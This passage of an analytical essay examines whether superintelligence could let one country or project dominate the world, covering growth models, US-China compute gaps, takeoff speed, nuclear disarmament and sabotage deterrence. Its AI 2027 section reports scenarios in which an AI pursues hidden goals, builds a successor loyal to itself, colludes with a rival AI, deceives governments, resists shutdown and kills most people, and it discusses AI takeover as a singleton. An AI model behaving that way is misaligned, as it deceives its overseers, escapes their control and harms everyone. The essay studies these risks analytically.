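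Mearsheimer also allows an exception. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he writes that a state could achieve global hegemony if it had clear nuclear superiority, meaning that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1947, but with 13 bombs it did not have that superiority.

### What superintelligence might change

A shortage of weapons would matter less with superintelligence. The American arsenal grew from 2 bombs to 170 in four years, doubling about every seven and a half months. If automated factories doubled a stock of weapons every month, the same growth would take a little over six months. The factories would still need metals, electricity and machines to start with, so the first few doublings would probably be much slower.

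War-weariness would also matter less. Robots would not protest to be sent home, as American soldiers did in Manila, and an occupation that once needed a million soldiers might need very few. Voters might still dislike a war of conquest, but they would have less reason to end it if none of their relatives were fighting.

With superintelligence, values could become either a weaker or a stronger restraint. An attack in 1948 would have needed a president, generals, aircrews and a Congress willing to pay for it, and any of them could have objected. An attack using superintelligence might depend on only a few people and the AI's goals. If its developers had trained it to refuse such orders, and the training held, it might be harder to override than an aircrew.

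A superintelligence could reduce doubts about a rival's progress by searching satellite pictures and intercepted messages for hidden plants, and could perhaps disable them without a war. But rivals could also catch up faster. Fuchs could give Moscow a design but not a reactor, whereas a thief who copied a finished AI system would need only computers to run it. A government that expected to lose its lead in months would be under more pressure to use it than Truman was.

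Other obstacles would remain. Several rivals now have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1946. Governments that wanted to share control of superintelligence by agreement would still have to decide who gives up what first. Better inspection could shorten how long each side is exposed, but the governments would still have no safe way to punish a great power that broke the rules.

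Wendt's argument that an empire cannot last would also be much weaker. It depends partly on the difficulty of holding people down, which surveillance and automated police could greatly reduce. The rest depends on rulers wanting the respect of equals, and a machine might not want anyone's respect.

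## Could the leading AI country outgrow the rest of the world?

The United States could have turned its atomic monopoly into a world state only by force. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher there, asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without force, by growing until the rest of the world's economy was negligible compared with its own. In his view, this would break no international norms. He calls the analysis speculative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

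### Growth that speeds up with size

Ordinary growth does not let a leading country outgrow the rest of the world. If American output is eight times British output and both double every 30 years, American output will still be eight times as large a century from now.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into AI and robot workers. These workers would raise output, which would pay for more of them, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

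He represents accelerating growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant (unrelated to the k in the country-size model). The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. At first they grow by 6% and 4% a year.

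| Years | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.6 | about 15,000 | 119 | over 99% |

The smaller bloc follows the same curve as the larger one, about eight years behind. That delay makes little difference until growth becomes fast, when it makes an enormous one. The equation breaks down shortly after 16.6 years, when the larger bloc's output becomes infinite. It represents a period of accelerating growth that other constraints, such as energy and materials, would later limit.

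Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He finds it plausible that the best possible technology would let both AI and factories double in weeks.

### Getting past half of world output

In the example, each bloc's growth depends only on its own output. But countries that trade help each other grow, so what matters is the size of the whole trading area. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with the countries that produce the other 75%, the equation predicts that they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others.

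Davidson thinks AI could let the United States outgrow the rest of the world, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would be about 73% of world output. But Britain started from a very small share and never produced much more than a tenth of world output, partly because Germany and the United States copied its machines.

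The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could start outgrowing the rest of the world at once. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes a step in this direction, with democracies building AI infrastructure together, and argues that they have only a short time in which to pull ahead. China has a smaller share of world output than the United States at market prices, but it makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, compared with about 17% for the United States. If growth comes mainly from building robots, the share of manufacturing may matter more than the share of output. Davidson grants that China could be the country that passes half of world output, especially if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-up.

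No country makes everything it needs, though. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all of the world's AI computing power comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan, TSMC. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

Davidson accepts that a break in trade would be expensive but thinks the leader could withstand it. Suppose the break cut every country's output to a third. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its original level in about 19 months. The leader might even win favourable terms just by threatening a break. The argument holds only if a break would hurt both sides about equally. If the leader lost five-sixths of its output and the others lost half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become a deficit of 10 to 20.

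### Can rivals copy fast enough?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. The leader has to invent new technology, while other countries can copy it, which is partly how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Companies can also train their models on answers from a rival's model, and engineers can take a robot apart to see how it works.

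Secrecy would also cost the leader a lot of money. An AI that can design better robots still needs factories, raw materials and, for a while, human workers to build them, and most of these are abroad. For example, American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers. German factories would then make the new robots, which would build more robots in Germany. Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing to be outside the United States even if the country has a large lead in AI.

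The equation gives a rough idea of how fast copying would have to be. In the example, the larger bloc at first grows 2 percentage points faster than the smaller one, so copying would have to add 2 points to the smaller bloc's growth to keep the shares at 60 and 40. As invention sped up, copying would have to speed up too, adding 20 points once both economies had grown tenfold.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that other countries could keep up by copying the leader's technology. In an online exchange with Davidson, he argued that engineers who take apart a foreign product work at human speed. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times as fast as normal, it would advance fifty years in six months, and whatever the engineers had learned would be out of date. Spying would also become harder, because no human would know the important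 secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of months might be enough for even a country as small as Israel to outgrow the rest of the world, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson replied that rivals would have AI too, and that copying should be easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the rivals' AI were about as good as the leader's, but he expected it to be far behind during an intelligence explosion. They then disagreed largely about factories. Progress in software must slow eventually, and rivals can then catch up in AI. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader needs to have more than half of the world's useful machinery by that time.

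If everyone else's machinery stayed the same, a country that began with a quarter of the world's machinery would have to double its stock about every four months to own more than half within a six-month lead. Israel, with perhaps 0.5%, would have to double its stock every 24 days. Davidson calculates that a single company with $1 trillion of machinery, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world, would need to double its stock every month for nine months. He estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, though he later said that better AI after an intelligence explosion might do it much faster. Kokotajlo expects faster factory growth than Davidson does, but says he is extremely unconfident in his best guess.

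Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The American government would have to block its own companies from making profitable sales to democracies as well as to China, which would make Americans poorer for a time. He finds it plausible that a small group would do this after a coup, with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend today's controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

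### What would stop the winners from splitting?

Outgrowing the rest of the world would also set a dangerous precedent. Suppose a hundred people each control 1% of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who see this coming may refuse to take part in the first round.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that AI might help its members make promises they couldn't break. A single country can hold together more simply, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. America's allies should perhaps worry more than he suggests, because the United States produces almost half of the bloc's output and would need very few partners to outgrow the rest of the bloc in turn.

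### Resources in space

Growth on Earth would stop when technology reached its limits, and countries that had fallen behind could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could prevent this by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, a temporary lead would become permanent. The leader could also increase its share if whoever arrived first could take everything, but Davidson doesn't know whether that would be possible.

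Other countries would have good reason to object, and international law would support them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, bars any state from making part of space its own by using or occupying it. American law does let companies keep what they mine there, so a takeover might begin gradually. But a country that took most of the solar system could hardly claim to have respected international norms.

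### When a head start lasts

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would become lasting economic dominance. The title refers to a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up in time to matter.

Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc. Let x be the gap in how good their AI is and z the gap in how widely they use it. The leader gets a head start of between three months and two years, which then fades. After that, if there is enough hardware for everyone, the gaps change each year by

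change in x = β·z − d·x

change in z = ρ·x − m·z

Here d is the rate at which the follower catches up in technology, and m the rate at which it catches up in using it. The leader learns by using AI (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). The gaps keep growing if

β·ρ > d·m

For example, if d and m are both 0.2, their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead dies out. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower keeps copying the leader's technology. In an intelligence explosion, d is negative because better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, so the gap widens by itself.

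A third gap, in hardware, matters when chips are scarce. Scarcity slows the leader at first because it can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, the shortage can later protect its lead, since the follower can't afford as many.

Sytsma ran the model with thousands of random combinations of these numbers. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, whether the head start was short or long. A longer head start mainly made the eventual gap larger. When investment responded quickly, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within twenty years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start, and in 62% of runs with a two-year one. In the other runs where the lead lasted, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after twenty years.

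These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The range for d includes an intelligence explosion in five-eighths of cases, so most runs were bound to diverge. Of the 2,024 runs that produced a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved an explosion, and in 80 of the other 82 the leader stayed ahead by reinvesting in hardware. The model also leaves out new alliances and assumes that the AI does what its owners want.

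If a follower took strong measures against the leader's chips, supply chains and research once the leader was five times as rich, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the relevant runs without an explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later.

### The American lead in late 2026

At the end of 2026 the United States has a large lead over China in hardware and a much smaller one in AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. Its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with about 10% for China, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Estimates of China's share vary with the measure used. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according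 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, but Epoch AI found that clusters in China provided 15% of the performance of large AI clusters in May 2025.

The largest sites differ even more. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They estimated its power capacity from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably contains. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022), with a 90% chance that it is between 36,000 and 141,000. Their central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and the top of their range is 12%. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger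 than Horinger, and Epoch AI projects in *Huawei Horinger* that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

China is short of advanced chips, not buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, little more than twice as much. Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that export controls restrict Huawei's main ways of making more of these chips. High-speed memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, the company would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

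This lead depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, equivalent to about a million H100s this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is twelve times the capacity of Horinger. In November, however, the United States began to require licences for some of this business.

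Chinese models follow American ones much more closely. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so anyone can download and run it. At the time of the announcement, Willison (2026) observed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no earlier open-weight model had scored so well against the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi matched a score that an American model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January. These are lags behind publicly available models, and American companies may have better ones that they have not released.

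AI capabilities are currently spreading to China quickly, even though it has far less computing power. That may not continue in an intelligence explosion, because if AI capability doubled every month, a 93-day lead would make the leader's AI about eight times as capable.

Even if both countries have equally good models, the one with more hardware can run more copies as AI workers. In the first half of 2026, the United States added nearly eight times as much computing power as China, enough to run nearly eight times as many new copies of the same model. In Sytsma's model, this kind of hardware gap can grow through reinvestment even if rivals keep copying the technology.

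American policy is still far from the effort Davidson thinks success would require. The government restricts chip sales to China, but American companies sell AI services around the world, and Amazon has published the weights of one of its models. The chip restrictions fit better with his scenario in which an allied bloc outgrows authoritarian countries than with one in which the United States also outgrows Germany and Japan.

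### Producing nearly everything without governing everyone

Even if one country produced 99% of world output, other countries would still have their own territory, police and armies. In the example, the smaller bloc's output triples while its share falls below 1%. Its people could be three times as rich without having to obey anyone new. Sytsma warns that calling an economic advantage decisive is "not a claim about coercive dominance".

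A large share of output has not always brought power over other countries. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about 5%. Two decades later, Britain defeated China in the First Opium War with better ships and guns. The leading AI country would presumably have better weapons too, but to gain power over others it would still have to use them or threaten to.

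Nuclear weapons make wealth less useful for coercion. Sam Winter-Levy, a proponent of a coalition on computing power, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States can't dictate to either country, because each could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a large enough economic lead would probably bring technology that could disarm such countries before they could retaliate. That may be right, but the leading country would then achieve dominance by military means.

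The leading country could still get much of what it wanted without force. It could buy foreign land and companies, or refuse to supply AI and medicines to governments that opposed it. Many governments would probably comply on most questions. But a government willing to stay poor could refuse, and a world state requires an authority that nobody can refuse.

The leading country might not want a world state anyway. If the United States led, Americans would produce nearly everything in a democratic world state but cast only one vote in 25. A dictator would not have to worry about being outvoted, but ruling other countries would bring very little that the leading country couldn't already make or buy. The best reason to take control of them would be fear that one of them might catch up.

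## The first superintelligence project as a world government

A country that outgrew the rest of the world would still need force, or a credible threat of it, to make other governments obey. In January 2026 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar described a faster route, in which the first project to build AGI gains so much power that it ends up governing everyone. They published the argument through Forethought as work in progress. It has three steps:

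1. Whoever builds the first AGI decides whom it obeys.
2. A large intelligence explosion soon turns the AGI into superintelligence, which gives the project a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The project then chooses what happens to everybody else.

Developers train an AI to follow written principles, and somebody must make the final decision when those principles are unclear or need changing. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project's own governing board would most naturally do this. They assume the developers have solved alignment, meaning the AI reliably does what the developers intend.

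With superintelligence, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. MacAskill and Hadshar call this list speculative. The project could still give its power away, for instance by publishing the AI so everyone had a copy. But because the project would make that decision, it would in effect govern the world, even without declaring itself a government.

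The argument works only if progress is very fast, continues for a long time and happens mostly inside the project. Rivals could catch up if progress soon stalled, and the owners of foreign chip factories could stop the project if it needed them. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that we can't rule out an intelligence explosion that meets all three conditions.

They think a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can watch the company, and can take it over. A government's project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war, or withhold the machines that make chips, until it shared its AI. A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies.

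MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a coalition of democracies, partly to prevent a dictatorship. If four leaders would all have to agree to seize the project, and each has a 20% chance of wanting to, the chance that all four do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This calculation assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but a war scare could affect all four at once. It also assumes that a leader with the data centres on his own territory would need the other three to seize the project.

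The proposal doesn't recommend a global democracy, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power and many voters might accept a dictatorship. Of people surveyed in 24 countries, 64% approved of government by the army or a powerful leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The preferred project would include eight countries with about 9% of humanity, so it would start out as a government that most people had no vote in.

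### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2027, AI takes over AI research. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is pursuing goals of its own, and the story splits depending on how they respond.

In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The American and Chinese AIs each urge their own side to arm. In 2029 they negotiate a peace in which a single new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves only the AIs that designed it, though people believe it serves both countries. Presidents and parliaments remain in place until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its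 factories.

In the other ending, a committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and builds successors whose reasoning people can check. The president merges the other American projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. China's AI betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 it sabotages the suppression of protests in China, and a bloodless coup follows. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government "under United Nations branding but obvious US control".

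This world state could form without conquest and with little consent. China's rulers fall because the AI they depend on is working for someone else. But the scenario describes the new government in only one sentence, and it doesn't explain why France or India, which have their own nuclear weapons, would join. It also depends on luck, since the American AI happens to be loyal and the Chinese one doesn't.

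The shutdown of Agent-4 may also be too easy. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a version in which Agent-4 resists, and describes this as plausible for an AI that capable.

### The dispute over takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed of an intelligence explosion as

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

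Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Effort grows slowly while people do the work, but once the AI does most of it, effort grows with the AI's intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same, and faster if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project without close competitors, whereas many projects could keep up if it took decades.

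The economist Robin Hanson argued against this picture in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements that spread between teams, so one small team was unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. Paul Christiano added in 2018 that an AI slightly worse than the one that starts an intelligence explosion would already be very useful. He therefore expected the world economy to double in four years before it first doubled in one, which would give other countries time to notice and respond. In 2019 Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a single superintelligent agent. He expected companies to automate AI research with many separate services, each doing a limited task.

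AI has so far developed more as Hanson and Christiano expected. Several companies have improved their models in small steps and remained close in capability. But outsiders can compare only public models, and one company could have a large lead with a model it has not released.

Bostrom was right that AI would contribute to its own improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

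Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace is harder than it sounds. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. AI researchers speed up only the methods, so these must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally,

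research effort = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, labour must then grow by a factor of four to nine (the square of two to three). Because the easy discoveries come first, Cotra guesses that the factor is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

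Whether it compounds is the crux. Tom Davidson, whose work on economic growth the last section covered, divides the feedback loop into links in *Updates from METR report* (2026). We can represent them with three numbers. When AI becomes twice as good, research labour rises by a factor of 2^a. Each doubling of labour raises total research effort by a factor of 2^b, where b is below 1 because experiments need computing power too. The next doubling then takes 2^d times as much effort as the last. With computing power fixed, progress speeds up if

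a·b > d

Suppose b is 0.5 and d is 1. If a is 2.5, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before. If a is 1.5, each takes about 19% longer and the explosion dies out. Davidson concludes from METR's finding that a is much higher than he had thought. The evidence on the other two links changed his view less, and he still thinks a shortage of computing power could stop the explosion. Even without an explosion, he expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast.

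Models' judgement is another possible limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. But METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A project that automates coding but can't choose good research questions will still have to wait for its human researchers to choose them.

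Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to show that, at an 80% success rate, the tasks *AI 2027* predicted AI could do are more than 100 times as long as those it does at these companies. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a doubling of research speed is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Both can be true because an AI that fails at long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time on short ones.

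A general speed-up makes an existing lead more valuable, but it doesn't put one project ahead, because rivals with similar AI also speed up. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which, in August 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times faster and DeepCent's 10 times faster. At those rates, OpenBrain makes 50 months of ordinary progress in two months, and DeepCent makes 20. No public evidence suggests such a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI today, so the evidence for fast progress is much stronger than the evidence that one project will get far ahead.

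### Could a leader disarm nuclear rivals?

To rule the world, the project would have to deal with countries that could destroy its cities. These countries protect their ability to retaliate by hiding weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could undermine this protection. Autonomous weapons could quickly knock out the enemy's command systems or nuclear weapons, and AI could use intelligence data to locate submarines and missiles. Military decisions made by AI could also start a war that nobody planned.

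*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a few thousand undersea drones find enemy submarines, follow them and wait for an order to attack together. Such an attack would have to be extremely reliable. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, it destroys all ten only 60% of the time. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, it needs a 99.9% chance against each. A single surviving Russian submarine of the newest type can carry 16 missiles, each with several nuclear warheads.

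The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, because a method that finds one may find them all. But no attacker could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so even a superintelligence would have to rely on simulations. It would also have to destroy land-based missiles and aircraft at the same moment, or shoot down whatever they launched.

AI can also help the side that hides. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that a country could use it to deceive an enemy's sensors and analysts. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would give any country the near-certainty it would need for a disarming attack.

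This is reassuring as long as both sides improve at similar speeds. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the weaker side could adapt in time. Construction of the first submarine in America's new Columbia class formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century. If an intelligence explosion packed decades of weapons research into a year or two, a rival could know what was wrong with its submarines and still be unable to replace them in time.

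The rival could also let machines retaliate if its leaders are dead, which would be quicker to set up but more dangerous. The Soviet Union built such a system, known as Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that automation strengthens deterrence by making retaliation more certain, and the opposing argument that it is highly dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness because of a NATO exercise. If an automated system misread an exercise, people might have no time to correct it.

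A leader might therefore eventually be able to disarm its rivals, but it would probably need a lead long enough to design, build and deploy new weapons in large numbers. Its rivals could see some of this happening.

### Would rivals wait?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a government that sees a rival close to dominance will sabotage the rival's project, first with spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They expect this threat to deter every government from trying for dominance. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They want states to maintain it by agreeing on what kinds of sabotage count as escalation, improving their cyberweapons, keeping AI chips away from rogue regimes, and perhaps letting AI inspectors check projects without revealing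 their secrets.

Whether a rival should sabotage the project depends on how likely it thinks the project is to achieve dominance. Suppose the rival rates the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the harm of a war at 200, and sabotage has an 80% chance of preventing the first and a 10% chance of causing the second. If p is the chance that the project will otherwise lead to dominance, sabotage prevents an expected harm of 80p and adds an expected harm of 20. The rival should sabotage the project if p is above 25%.

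These numbers are invented, but they show why information matters. A government that puts p at 10% will wait, even though a single breakthrough could raise the true figure to 90% within weeks. Jason Ross Arnold called this an "observability problem" in 2025. Spies can count chips and power stations more easily than they can detect a better training method, so a rival may act too late to stop a dangerous project, or may attack a harmless one.

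Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Sabotage differs greatly from deterrence because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while a saboteur has to act before the feared event, based on an estimate. Sabotage may also only delay that event. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, probably built by the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran went on to install many more.

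Sabotage may even help the leader. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% at first and 40% later, while Chinese attacks do less damage, partly because the Americans have more computing power. Better AI is less useful against bombing than against cyberattacks, but China would risk nuclear retaliation if it bombed the United States.

If this kind of deterrence works, it prevents a world state, because no project gets far enough ahead to become one. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that the prospect of a world government could drive excluded countries to steal the AI, cut corners on safety or attack. They therefore want the project to share its benefits with those countries and credibly assure them that it will respect their sovereignty.

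The assurances would be hard to make credible, since a project that can disarm everyone can also break its promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests building controls into AI chips so that a state could guarantee that its AI work would not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power changed. Rivals would have to trust the chips, and a superintelligence might find a flaw in them that no human inspector could find.

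*AI 2027* uses a stronger version of the same idea. Both countries replace their chips with ones that run only a jointly designed AI, and this AI puts the treaty above any later orders. Once it controls most of the chips, neither government can safely break the agreement. But an AI that can hold two superpowers to a treaty may already be a singleton, even though both countries keep their own governments.

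### People who rule through AI, and AI that rules

A government that uses superintelligence to control the world's armed forces is clearly a state by Weber's definition. An AI that takes power for itself is harder to classify. Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers both, because a singleton "may, but need not, resemble any familiar form of human governance" (quoted in Zweibelson, 2023, *The Singleton Paradox*).

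The racing ending of *AI 2027* describes a singleton that is not a world state. By 2029 one AI controls the outcome of every important decision, but it doesn't publicly claim the right to use force. People still obey their own governments and think of the United States and China as separate states. After the AI has killed almost everyone, it holds the whole Earth as territory but has no population left to govern.

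If any group of people could give the AI a new order that conflicts with its goals and have it obey, they rule through it. This may not be obvious to outsiders. Even the people concerned may not know, because officials who always follow an AI's advice never find out whether they could refuse it.

People can also lose control to other people without noticing. In *AI 2027*, some executives consider training the AI to appear loyal to the company and government while secretly obeying only them. The committee in charge responds by letting every member read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI. MacAskill and Hadshar's first step, in which the project decides whom the AGI obeys, may therefore involve a struggle inside the project before any with the rest of the world.

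### Would it last?

Bostrom suggests that security technology could keep a singleton in power. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further, arguing that an AGI-run institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Human institutions drift because their members die and successors read old documents in new ways. An AI is digital, so an institution could store an exact copy of the original AI and ask it what the founders meant. It could also keep several copies in different places and replace any that disagreed with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

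Copying doesn't protect against a mistake in the original. If the founders trained the AI badly, every copy has the same flaw and the majority will confirm it. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but an argument or a computer virus that corrupts one might corrupt them all.

On the other side, past dictatorships have not been very stable, as Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes in *Singleton*. He leaves out popular revolutions, which good surveillance would prevent, and points out that France changed course after Robespierre fell, as did the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died. He calls this an informal impression that needs proper research.

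Several of these changes came when a ruler died. In a 2008 chapter on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan regarded succession as a main weakness of such regimes and feared that technology would remove it. In an essay published by the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin summarises Caplan's argument that rulers could live much longer and screen their successors for loyalty. An AI ruler would not need a successor. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

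Somin also worries that a democratic world state would become a dictatorship. A 1% risk each year adds up to 63% over a century, not the 37% he calculates, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship. Likewise, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 63% chance of falling within a century. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an annual risk of falling of about one in 1.4 million, far lower than any government has achieved.

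A world state would have no foreign enemies, which is perhaps the best reason to expect it to outlast earlier regimes. Armstrong suggests studying isolated societies, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868 and kept foreign contact to a minimum for most of that time. They let about 260 lords keep their lands and soldiers, but made them spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. The arrangement held until American warships arrived in 1853. Within fifteen years, two of the larger domains led the overthrow of the shogun.

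Judging from the single example of Japan, isolation helps a government last, and letting regions keep their own armies is a risk even after two centuries of peace. A world state like Wendt's could face the same risk, because its members might also keep their armies. Armstrong notes that there has been no large, isolated and recent democracy to compare, so we can learn little from Japan about whether a democratic world state would last.

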